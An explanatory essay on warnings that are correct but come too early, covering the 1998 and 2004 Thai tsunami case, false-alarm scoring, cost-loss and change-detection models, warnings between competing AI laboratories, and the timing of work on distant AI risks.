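# Correct warnings that come too early and what mistiming costs

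## What it means to be right too early

A warning can be right about a danger and wrong about when it will come. In the summer of 1998 Smith Dharmasaroja, a Thai government meteorologist, announced that a tsunami would strike Thailand "for sure". A wave had just killed more than a thousand people in Papua New Guinea, and Smith, largely self-taught in seismology, believed that pressure along the same fault line would sooner or later send one to the resort island of Phuket. *His Warning Ignored, Thai Meteorologist Now Plays Key Role* (Barta, 2005) describes what followed. Villagers on the west coast thought the wave was imminent and ran for the hills, causing traffic accidents. More than 10,000 tourists cancelled their trips, according to the governor at the time. Officials in Phuket sent out pickup trucks with loudspeakers to calm people on the beaches and told Smith to stay away. No wave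 came, and Smith retired in 1999, widely ridiculed. On 26 December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami killed some 5,300 people in Thailand and left another 3,600 missing, according to Fox News' *Thai predicted tsunami no one listened*. Within a week the prime minister had called Smith back to build a warning system.

Cases like this turn up wherever people try to foresee harm: in weather, epidemics, financial markets, pollution, software and, lately, artificial intelligence. They all raise the question of how much belief, money and readiness people lose by sounding the alarm or starting to prepare well before the harm arrives. An *early warning that comes true* is a warning of a real danger that arrives later than its audience had reason to expect. The audience's expectation matters because it may not come from the warning itself. The 1998 prediction that Barta quotes gave no date, for example,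 so the villagers supplied their own. A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that does not happen within the stated place and time. A *missed event* is a harm that arrives without a warning.

### Scoring a warning

Forecasters and aid agencies usually judge warnings with a table of two rows and two columns.

| | The harm arrives in the stated place and time | The harm does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
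| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Missed event | All clear |

The top row of the table gives the *false alarm ratio*, the share of all warnings that turn out to be false alarms. In one British trial of flood advisories, flooding followed 9 of the 36 advisories, so the other 27, or 75 percent, were false alarms. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of the table to work out when humanitarian agencies should act on a forecast. In that version, a disaster counts only if it happens within the forecast's lead time, the interval between the warning and the harm.

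Thailand had a tsunami warning but no tsunami in 1998, which counts as a false alarm, and a tsunami but no official warning in 2004, which counts as a miss. One correct idea about one fault line thus produced two errors and no hit. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, explain that a forecast shifted in space or time is penalized once where the event happened and again where the forecaster had put it. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) gives the example of a storm forecast 10 km from its true position. A standard score for such forecasts is hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The misplaced storm scores 0/(0+1+1), which is zero. A forecaster who had said nothing would score 0/(0+0+1),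 also zero, but with one fewer error.

Pic and colleagues add that the double penalty is harsher for sharp forecasts than for blurry ones. Human forecasters are likewise tempted to be vague, because they can't get a date wrong if they don't give one. One reader drew that lesson in the comments on *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a LessWrong forum post. Another replied that people who make only vague claims start with no credit and never earn any.

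The usual fix is to widen the window in which a warning counts as correct. The thunderstorm forecasters look for a match anywhere in a square about 33 km across. Economists who test signals of financial crisis have done the same with time. *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System* describes a window of 24 months before the crisis, in which a signal a year ahead counts for as much as a signal a month ahead. A signal 25 months ahead would count as false. A seven-year window would make Smith's 1998 warning a hit, but a hundred-year window would do the same for nearly any warning, so the choice of width needs a reason.

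### How early is too early

Whether a warning is too early or too late depends on how long people need to act on it. If a harm is due in 2040 and the response takes 12 years, a warning in 2028 is on time, even though its audience will see nothing happen for more than a decade. A warning in 2034 is six years too late, although the harm is still six years away. A warning in 2010 comes 18 years before anyone has to start responding, and during that time somebody must keep it credible or keep the preparations in working order.

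A warning can come too late to build a drainage canal but too early to evacuate, because responses to the same danger take different amounts of time. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that a short-term forecast doesn't leave enough time to dig a canal, while a seasonal forecast leaves time to clear existing ones, and a flood drill takes hours or days.

Thailand's response to the tsunami offers a rough test of whether Smith's warning came too early. The Star's *A world without warning* (2014) records that Patong Beach had three warning towers by April 2005 and Phuket had 15 by December. The first deep-sea buoy for detecting tsunamis was deployed in late 2006 and the last two in December 2010. The towers therefore took a year and the whole system six, even with the catastrophe fresh in everyone's mind and officials promising to spare no expense. Smith gave his speech about six and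 a half years before the wave, so the warning that made him a laughing stock left roughly enough time to build the system.

That calculation needs a date for the harm, and some dangers have one. Programmers knew exactly when two-digit years would roll over in the Y2K bug. They also know that older Unix systems that count seconds in 32 binary digits will run out of numbers in 2038, as The Conversation explains. Pandemics, market crashes and the dangers that people fear from AI have only a range of possible dates, so anyone who wants to be late only rarely has to accept being early most of the time. Suppose a harm is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 2030 and 2070, and the response again takes 12 years. To have a 90 percent chance of being ready, people must finish by 2034 and therefore start in 2022. If the harm then arrives in 2050, the middle of the range, the finished preparations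 will have stood idle for 16 years. Starting in 2038 would avoid those idle years but leave an even chance of being late.

### Four reasons why nothing happened

When the expected day passes quietly, observers see the same thing whichever of four explanations is true.

When a warning has not come true, the danger may never have been real. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because officials believed it caused cancer in people, but later evidence cleared it. The danger may also be real but still to come, as it was in Thailand in 1998.

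Or the response averted it. Governments heard in the 1980s that a thinning ozone layer would cause skin cancers, and they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. A critic has since cited the ozone scare as a predicted disaster that did not happen. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) uses the episode to argue that prophets get less credit afterwards the more people believed them beforehand. The wider name for this is the *preparedness paradox*: successful prevention leaves no visible harm, so the preparation looks needless. Economists have run into it in their own models. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* cites an "impossibility theorem" from the economist Bussière, on which a crisis signal that governments use to head off crises will, by that very use, stop predicting them accurately. (The management writers Day and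 Dennis, in *How firms can overcome the paradox of preparedness*, mean something else by their similar phrase, namely that firms with a credible warning of uncertain timing mostly do nothing.)

The remaining possibility is that the harm was always unlikely and did not happen. Someone who correctly gives a harm a 5 percent chance on ten separate occasions has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it occur. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that most warnings worth giving are of unlikely harms, because a very bad event justifies an alarm even when its probability is low. Audiences often mistake a probability for a firm prediction. Before the 1998 El Niño season, farmers in southern Africa planted less because forecasters expected drought. The drought did not occur, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report a public backlash from people who had understood a raised chance of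 low rainfall as a certainty.

Hindsight makes these four explanations hard to tell apart. People looking back know that no disaster came, which the forecaster did not know, and that fact fits all four. *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness* points out that an ordinary person in 1999 could not know whether preparing early for Y2K would turn out prudent or unnecessary. Hindsight also flatters forecasters whose warnings come true. Smith became a hero in 2005, yet *Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis* concludes that nobody could reasonably have expected an effective warning given the knowledge and procedures of the time. A seismologist told Barta that the evidence for a Thai tsunami lay deep in old historical records. Most scientists agreed with the officials who dismissed Smith in 1998.

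Telling the explanations apart takes more evidence than a day without harm. Showing that a danger was never real requires testing the mechanism. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and checked each against later science. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met that standard, about a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third remained undecided. The finding is a good reason to distrust lists of famous false alarms, but it doesn't show how often warnings in general are false, because critics of regulation supplied most of the cases and the strict definition leaves out scares that regulators never acted on, such as the supposed link between the measles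 vaccine and autism. One of the four is also debatable, since the American decision in 1976 to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread may have been reasonable given the risk at the time.

A claim that a warning averted disaster needs evidence, either from comparing places that acted with places that did not, or from repair records that show what would have failed. Without such evidence, anyone whose prediction failed can say that the warning worked. If the danger may still be coming, the test is whether its cause is still building up, because a run of quiet years can wrongly suggest that the warning was false. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines someone who takes 100 mg of an untested drug against advice, then 250, then 500, and grows surer after each harmless dose that the adviser is a fraud, until the next dose of 1,000 mg is fatal.

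Some arithmetic shows why the inference fails. Suppose the adviser first gave even odds that the drug has a lethal dose below 1,000 mg, equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. The chance that it lies below 500 mg is then one in four. If the user survives 500 mg, the probability that the drug is dangerous at all should fall from a half to a third, so the warning rightly loses some credit. But the next 500 mg is riskier than the first, because the chance that the lethal dose lies in that range has risen from one in four to one in three.

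A single case can't settle whether a low-probability warning was justified. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* proposes using long, properly scored track records instead, and it is hard to see what else would work.

### What mistiming costs

Warning people and intervening are separate acts, and each can go wrong without the other. Smith's warning emptied hotels although no authority had done anything about tsunamis. A government that had quietly put up towers in 1998 would have spent money without frightening anyone. It is just as common for intervention to fall short after a warning. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues note that before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, agencies had 11 months of early warning, but donors had funded only 47 percent of the appeal. Within two months of the formal declaration of famine, funding exceeded the original request. They advise matching the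 action to the probability, so that a small chance of flooding triggers a drill, which does little harm if it is unnecessary, and only a large chance triggers an evacuation.

Mistimed warnings and interventions do three kinds of harm. One is lost credibility. The *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in trust or response caused by earlier false alarms. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* traces the idea to a 1984 book by Breznitz. Mackie thinks the effect is avoidable: people who understand why an alarm came to nothing will usually respond to the next one, and a properly worded warning isn't refuted when nothing happens, any more than fire insurance is when the house doesn't burn. The boy in the fable was lying, but people can stop responding even to an honest warner they still trust. A reader of the LessWrong post observed that if a shepherd stands to lose a hundred times the cost of an alarm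 and the neighbours stand to lose only ten times that cost, the shepherd will want to raise the alarm far more often than the neighbours will want to respond.

In Thailand the loss may have spread to Smith's successors. On the morning of the tsunami, the Meteorological Department knew about the earthquake and a possible wave about an hour before the water arrived, but issued no warning. The department said it could not judge the size of the waves and feared harming tourism and angering the government. Smith said the staff were afraid of being blamed for a wrong forecast. *Warnings and none*, a mailing-list post by Phil, quotes a report in the Thai newspaper The Nation in which an official asked what would have happened if they had evacuated full hotels and no wave had come. Smith is not a neutral witness, and none of this proves that the scorn of 1998 silenced anyone in 2004, but fear of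 a false alarm was clearly a factor in the decision.

Spent resources are easier to count. They include the crops African farmers did not plant and the 1995 evacuation of some 200,000 Dutch people from behind dykes that then held. Hansen and Tickner found that the costs of their four false alarms were mainly economic, although the 1976 vaccinations also led to some deaths.

The third cost is lost opportunity. Political attention runs out. *Why we fail to prepare for disasters* (Harford, 2020) cites an international monitoring board that warned, before Covid-19, of "a cycle of panic and neglect" in preparing for epidemics. When the danger does not come soon, stockpiles also expire, trained people leave and budgets shrink, a process called *readiness decay*. In Phuket in 2014, for example, The Star found that thieves had stripped copper cable from eight of the island's 11 emergency radio stations,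 which the authorities then had to repair. The government's phone alert app worked only in Thai, and signs marking the way to high ground had rusted away at many popular beaches.

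## Models of when to issue a warning

The only way to avoid all false alarms is never to warn, but then every harm comes without warning. Since the 1920s, meteorologists have had a formula for how many false alarms to accept.

### The cost-loss rule

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain the formula with Aesop's shepherd boy. When villagers run to the hillside they lose C, the value of the work they leave undone, whether or not they find a wolf. If they stay where they are, they lose nothing on a quiet day and L, the value of the eaten sheep, when a wolf comes. Let p be the probability of a wolf. Staying put then costs pL on average and responding costs C, so the boy should cry wolf whenever

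pL > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

The rule sets the *warning threshold*, the probability of harm at which the boy sounds the alarm, equal to C/L, the *cost-loss ratio*. Roulston and Smith suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 and a wolf eats three sheep worth $200 each. C is then $60 and L is $600, so the boy should shout when the probability of harm reaches 10 percent.

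A boy who follows this rule will often be wrong. If every suspicious noise meant a 10 percent chance of a wolf, nine in ten of his warnings would be false alarms. The village would still break even, because ten responses would cost $600, the same as one attack. The villagers in the fable gave up after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

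The 90 percent rate of false warnings is an upper limit, since some noises will point to a wolf more strongly. If the boy's estimates are accurate and are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average probability of a wolf when he warns is 55 percent, so only 45 percent of his warnings are false.

### When false alarms put people off

The rule assumes that everyone responds. Roulston and Smith drop that assumption by adding a *compliance rate*, q, the chance that people act when warned. A warning then costs qC + (1 − q)pL on average: some people pay for the response, and the rest take their chances with the wolf. Write c for the cost-loss ratio and t for the warning threshold. If forecasts are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the average cost, as a fraction of L, is

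J = 1/2 + qc(1 − t) − q(1 − t²)/2.

The 1/2 is the average loss with no warnings. The middle term is the cost of responding, and the last term is the loss that responding prevents.

If q is a fixed number, J is lowest at t = c, which is the original rule. Villagers who ignore half of all warnings at random therefore cost the village money, but they give the boy no reason to change when he shouts. The answer changes only if his threshold affects their response. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and, presumably, more trust. Roulston and Smith take the simplest version, q = t, in which a boy who warns at 10 percent gets a 10 percent response and one who warns only when certain gets everybody. Putting t in place of q and setting the slope of J to zero gives

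c − 2ct − 1/2 + 3t²/2 = 0,

and the solution that minimizes the cost is

t = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)]/3.

As c approaches zero, the best threshold approaches 1/√3, or about 58 percent. At the shepherd's ratio of 0.1 it is 59 percent, almost six times the simple rule's 10 percent. The British weather service used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the simple rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that public impatience with false alarms may justify it.

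Working the shepherd's case through both thresholds shows where the gain comes from.

| With q = t and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 | Warn at 10% | Warn at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that are false alarms | 45% | 21% |
| Wolves that come without a warning | 1% | 34% |
| Chance that villagers respond to a warning | 10% | 59% |
| Average cost each time the boy makes a forecast | $276 | $199 |

With no warnings, the cost would be $300. The stricter boy gives no warning of a third of the wolves but still saves more sheep, because people come when he calls. But if the villagers always responded, a boy who warned at 10 percent would reduce the cost to $57. Persuading people to tolerate false alarms would therefore be worth much more than avoiding them, if anyone could do it.

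How far to raise the threshold depends on how quickly people lose patience. Roulston and Smith represent this with an intolerance parameter, λ, and set compliance, q, equal to t^λ, where t is the threshold. When λ is 0, everyone always responds. When it is 1, compliance equals the threshold, as above. When it is 3, only 22 percent of people respond at a 60 percent threshold, and only one in a thousand at a 10 percent threshold.

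An even spread of forecasts is also unrealistic for disasters, since forecasters are rarely 80 or 90 percent sure of one. Roulston and Smith therefore repeat the calculation with forecasts that become scarcer as the probability rises. For rare events and impatient audiences, the best threshold then lowers the average cost by less than 5 percent compared with the simple rule, because the audience responds only to near-certain warnings and the forecaster can hardly ever give one. In one of their cases, the harm occurs about 10 percent of the time but only one forecast in 400 reaches 60 percent, so a forecaster who waited for 60 percent would miss about 98 percent of the harms. Raising the threshold helps most when confident forecasts are common and the audience is only slightly impatient. It can then cut the average cost by more than half.

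The model depends on how compliance changes with the warning threshold, which nobody had measured when Roulston and Smith wrote. They call the relationship "poorly understood" and expect it to be more complicated than their formula, since people watch what their neighbours do and may remember only recent alarms. Psychologists and weather researchers have since tried to measure it. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish the probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs. A forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" has to guess those people's cost-loss ratio and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

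### Warning early or waiting to be sure

In the fable of the shepherd boy who cried wolf, the wolf is either there or not, so the fable can't represent a warning that comes too early. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) includes time in its model, which combines the signals a monitor picks up, how people respond given their memory of how good earlier alerts were, and what they can do with the lead time. A more sensitive monitor gives people longer to act but raises more false alerts, which weaken their response to later ones.

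Paté-Cornell's later example, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (2004), is a smoke alarm. If it is too sensitive, people switch it off, and if it is not sensitive enough, the fire is out of hand before it sounds. She concludes that the right threshold is one at which people will still respond and still have time to. Suppose a sensitive alarm gives ten minutes' notice but only half the residents heed it, and 95 percent of those who do get out. It saves about 48 percent of residents. A less sensitive alarm gives four minutes' notice, and 90 percent heed it. If four minutes is enough for 40 percent of those to escape, it saves 36 percent of residents, and the early alarm is better even though half the residents ignore it. If four minutes is enough for 60 percent, the later alarm saves 54 percent and is the better choice. Choosing between the alarms therefore requires knowing what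 people do with the extra minutes, not just how many false alarms there are.

The trade-off also affects which signs to watch. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student, Paul Fischbeck, reported to NASA on the tiles that shielded the space shuttle from heat. They counted poorly bonded tiles, an early sign of trouble, and put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought the estimate too high, because shuttles kept returning without having lost tiles, and asked a contractor to redo it. The contractor counted tiles that had actually come off in flight. Only one had done so in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. It rose back to about 1 in 1,000 after two more tiles came off. The contractor had replaced a sign with plenty of data with one that would become informative only when it was nearly too late. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia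 was lost on re-entry after debris had hit its left wing. The 1990 study did not fully predict the accident, since it had not examined the panels on the wing's edge that the debris seems to have struck first.

*Quickest change detection*, a branch of statistics, quantifies the trade-off. An observer watches a stream of data and tries to detect a change in its behaviour soon after it happens, such as the start of an epidemic or a machine beginning to fail. The time of the change is unknown. In this theory, a false alarm is an alarm raised before the change. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe the standard method, which keeps a running score. Each observation adds the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood after the change and its likelihood before. The score never drops below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a limit, b.

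Before the change the score tends to sink, and only a run of bad luck carries it up to b. Such runs become exponentially rarer as the limit rises, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^b. After the change the score climbs steadily, by an average amount I each period, and needs about b/I periods to reach the limit. Choosing b to allow one false alarm every γ periods on average therefore gives

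delay ≈ log γ / I.

The quantity I measures how much information each period brings, in units called nats. An annual indicator brings 0.5 nats a year if the change shifts its average by one standard deviation (the usual size of its random ups and downs). An observer who accepts a false alarm every 10 years will then notice the change after about 4.6 years, and one who accepts a false alarm only every 100 years will notice it after about 9.2. Each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds 4.6 years to the delay.

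The formula becomes accurate as the time between false alarms grows without limit, and 10 years is too short for the delays to be more than rough estimates. They still show how waiting to protect a reputation for accuracy can use up the time a warning is meant to provide. If the harm follows eight years after the first detectable change, an observer who tolerates a false alarm every decade leaves people a little over three years to prepare. One who tolerates a false alarm every century warns them about a year after the harm. Data that provided 1 nat a year would halve both delays.

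In this standard version, an alarm one week early counts as just as false as one ten years early, even if the danger it warns of later arrives. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative for deciding when to replace a machine part, with separate penalties for how early and how late the replacement comes. Replacing a part shortly before it fails therefore incurs only a small penalty. This is a fairer way to score a warning about a danger that is real but slow to arrive.

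### Who pays for a false alarm

In all these models, somebody adds up the losses for everyone. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who wrote the LessWrong post on crying wolf, uses the same sum to argue that audiences should tolerate far more false alarms than they do. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, then up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. Grace thinks people treat a single failed warning as a disgrace, so those who see a real danger save their one chance to warn for a danger nobody could deny. In Grace's view, people who defend AI safety researchers by hurrying to say that no researcher ever cried wolf about an early chatbot make this worse, because they accept that doing so even once would have been shameful.

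The arithmetic seems sound, but it doesn't address an objection from one of the post's readers, that the shepherd has more to lose than the neighbours. That reader put the ratio of loss to cost at 100 for the shepherd and 10 for the neighbours. Under the cost-loss rule, the shepherd should then shout at a probability of 1 percent, but the neighbours should get up only at 10 percent. Teaching them about probability won't change what happens between those figures, because the shepherd is right to call and the neighbours are right to stay in bed.

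Payment might persuade neighbours to respond to a shepherd's warning. Suppose that turning out costs each person $10, and that a successful wolf costs each neighbour $100 and the shepherd $1,000. At a 5 percent chance of a wolf, a neighbour who turns out spends $10 to avoid an expected loss of $5. The shepherd's expected loss is $50, so the shepherd could pay six neighbours $5 each to make up the difference, spend $10 on turning out as well, and still gain $10. When warners ask others to bear the cost of precautions, offering to share it may do more than another argument for tolerating false alarms.

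Stating the probability also helps, but only if the audience takes it into account. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Woods (2022) imagines a boy who says exactly what he believes. The villagers come the first time and find nothing. Fewer come the second time, and the third time nobody comes and the wolf eats them all. The first two false alarms should barely have reduced their trust. Suppose a villager begins by thinking it equally likely that the boy's warnings carry a real 5 percent chance of a wolf and that they mean nothing. After two false alarms, the villager's confidence that the warnings mean something should fall from 50 to 47 percent. It would take 43 false alarms in a row to bring it below 10 percent.

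Whether the villagers were mistaken also depends on what they stood to lose. With only sheep at stake and Roulston and Smith's ratio of 10 percent, they could have believed the boy completely and still been right to stay in bed. They were wrong because the wolf could eat them too. A reader commenting on the parable noted that someone who panics on hearing "5 percent" has misunderstood the boy, but that if the boy shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is above 5 percent, people will learn to ignore him, as they ignore car alarms.

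### Warnings between rivals

An audience may also suspect that the warner gains from being believed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that the chief executive of OpenAI, a competitor, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

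*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines the effects of such suspicion. Two competing AI laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because either could gain if the other slowed down, each suspects the other of inflating the risk. Both fear losing their place in the race, so they demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper's author calls this a hysteresis trap. In Roulston and Smith's model, a careful warner raises the threshold for issuing a warning so that people keep responding, but here the listeners have raised their own threshold for acting, and more careful wording by the warner would do little to lower it.

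A laboratory that discloses only its most frightening results can undermine trust in whatever it shares. The model implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to check the evidence itself. This makes early warnings harder to believe, because the first laboratory to see a danger is likely to have results that others can't yet reproduce.

Proof would remove the suspicion that a warning is exaggerated. But in Ding's model, a rival may speed up even when the evidence is verified and nobody doubts the danger, because the warning suggests that the laboratory giving it is technically ahead. Laboratories with a real lead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

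A government might try to get the missing warnings by paying for them. In Ding's example, the chance of an accident starts at 3.6 percent. A warning lowers that chance by helping defenders, and a rival's rush raises it. The reward is in the model's own units of value.

| Outside reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
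|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

A moderate reward for warning helps, but a large one does harm. With no reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the warner would also suffer from an accident and speaks only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger from the rival. The largest gain comes from letting laboratories report to defenders in confidence. Some laboratories with a lead then report privately, which gives the rival less reason to try to catch up after each public warning. The model shows that a warning can be true, verified and believed and still make people less safe, but Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't measure the size of the effect in the real industry.

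### When the event happens only once

Shepherds and weather forecasters give many warnings and can learn from the results. People warning of the first pandemic of a new kind, or the first catastrophe caused by AI, have no such series of cases to learn from, and some models handle this lack of past cases better than others.

The cost-loss rule holds up best, since comparing pL with C makes sense for a single decision. But p is hard to know. Roulston and Smith assume reliable forecasts, meaning that a wolf comes on one in ten of the days when the boy puts the chance at 10 percent. Testing that assumption takes more than one event. The track records that Grace recommends could test it, but judging by the 43 failed warnings in the parable, they would have to be long, and skill at forecasting elections or storms may not carry over to an unprecedented danger.

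The rule also compares acting with never acting, although people who face one event of uncertain date can often wait and learn more. Suppose a $10 million precaution would prevent a $100 million loss that has a 20 percent chance of ever happening. Since 20 percent is more than the cost-loss ratio of 10 percent, acting is the right choice under the rule. But suppose a year of research would show whether the danger is real, and a real danger has only a 5 percent chance of striking in that year. Waiting then costs $2.9 million on average, with $1 million from the risk that the loss happens during the year and $1.9 million from the precaution if it is needed afterward. If a real danger instead has a 50 percent chance of striking within the year, waiting costs $11 million on average, and acting at once is better.

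*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst who sees signs of an attack and must decide whether to alert a superior now or wait for more. The analyst updates the probabilities as signals arrive and weighs them against the time a response would need. Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to Pearl Harbor in December 1941, where analysts misread the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which was itself a strong signal. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but they find that the consequences were grave enough that such reasoning would have given decision makers valuable information.

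Roulston and Smith's case for a high threshold weakens when there is only one warning to give. A shepherd holds back today to keep the villagers' trust for later warnings. If there are none, that trust has no further use, and earlier experience has already fixed how many people will respond. With q fixed, the best threshold falls from 59 percent to the cost-loss ratio of 10 percent. But people who foresee a single catastrophe usually warn of it many times over the years, and their audience may count each quiet year as a false alarm. If their warning seems to fail, the same audience may also be less likely to heed other people's warnings about different dangers.

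One version of quickest change detection, for a single change, limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm instead of the average time between false alarms, but it needs a prior estimate of when the change will come. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) simulates this version with 0.5 nats of information per observation and a 1 percent chance of the change at each step. If the observations are annual, accepting a 12 percent chance of a false alarm means detecting the change 6.9 years late on average. Cutting that chance to 5.9 percent raises the average delay to 8.9 years, and cutting it to 0.56 percent raises it to 13.9. The simple logarithmic formula gives a delay of only 5.6 years for the 5.9 percent chance, which is why Veeravalli and Banerjee caution against relying on it unless the chance of a false alarm is very small.

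An observer whose data are uninformative can still limit false alarms by waiting until the change has probably happened, but the wait can be absurdly long. If the change has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and the chance of a false alarm must stay below 5 percent, the observer has to wait about 300 years before issuing a warning.

Even with good data, people using the method have to specify what the observations will look like after the change. Factory engineers can learn this from earlier breakdowns. For the first event of its kind, warners must infer it from theory or from events that seem similar. If they choose badly, they may watch the wrong indicator for years while its score stays near zero.

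## Models of when to spend effort on a distant risk

Preparing for a danger usually takes longer than warning of it, so people who expect harm decades from now must choose which work to start now and which to leave until later. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, discussed this choice in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. The essay is about existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

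### Which work can wait

Ord's reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same effort would have achieved more later, when it was clearer what to work on.

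Four other considerations favour starting early, but they apply to different kinds of work.

| Consideration | Favours | Work it moves | Ord's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Later | Research on a specific threat | Ten years on what proves to be the wrong part of AI safety |
| Course setting | Earlier | Finding out which risks and methods matter | A movement that trains specialists when it needs generalists |
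| Self-improvement | Earlier | Education, better management, political influence | A degree at the start of a career |
| Growth | Earlier | Investment, fundraising, recruitment | An hour of recruiting that yields a hundred hours of later work |
| Serial depth | Earlier | Research whose steps must follow one another | A skyscraper, which goes up one storey at a time |

Nearsightedness does little to reduce the value of money, recruits and influence, because people can direct them to whatever problem proves important. Ord guesses that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much. If both guesses are relative to later research, an hour of recruiting today would be worth more than a hundred hours of research today. But a movement's growth slows once it has reached the people who are easiest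 to interest, and growing too fast can change its values or break it up.

Ord is least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a newer reason to start long projects: AI systems may be able to finish research that people leave incomplete.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord allows for some early research, to learn whether a risk is credible or to earn academic respect. One early reader wanted more of it, arguing that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Another pointed out that if most safety research will happen more than 20 years from now, then if AI arrives in ten years, someone who starts now will have done a much larger share of the total.

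### Work for AI that comes soon or late

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents two models. Both compare an extra unit of work on safety for human-level AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years (by 2035), with a unit of work for AI that arrives "later", in 20 to 70 years.

The models assume logarithmic returns. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a few powers of ten, then going from 10 to 100 researcher-years improves the chance of solving it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of x, the total work the problem will receive, and one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/x. An extra researcher-year adds ten times as much to the chance of success on a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as on one that will get 1,000. If AI arrives early, there is less time for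 work, so each unit of work aimed at that scenario adds more.

In the direct-value model, today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of soon work divided by the value of later work is then

[p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

Here S stands for soon and L for later, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be (the correction for nearsightedness), and r is the total work each problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for later AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely.

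In the growth model, by contrast, work leads to more work. If someone adds 1 percent to all the work done so far, the total stays 1 percent higher until the solution is needed. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 percent is worth the same whatever the total, so the arrival date no longer matters. The value of a unit of work depends instead on how much work people have already done, because each unit is a larger share of a smaller field. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, in favour of later.

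The estimates varied widely. Each row of this table changes one estimate and keeps the others at their medians. An answer above 1 favours spending effort soon.

| Estimate | Median | Range | Direct-value answer | Growth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 2.6–26 | 0.5–5.1 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 1.1–6.6 | not used |
| Total work to come and done, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 | 0.5–9.9 | not used |
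| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 | not used | 0.2–2.2 |
| All at their extremes | | | 0.1–153 | 0.2–17 |

The direct-value answer is fairly stable, because it reverses only if the total work needed on the later problem is estimated to be very low. The growth answer reverses easily. Cotton-Barratt concludes that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other, and weakly favours more work on early AI.

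Cotton-Barratt also warns that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success rose with the square root of effort instead, the factor of 10 in the direct-value model would shrink to about 3.2. The answer would then be 1.04, which favours neither side.

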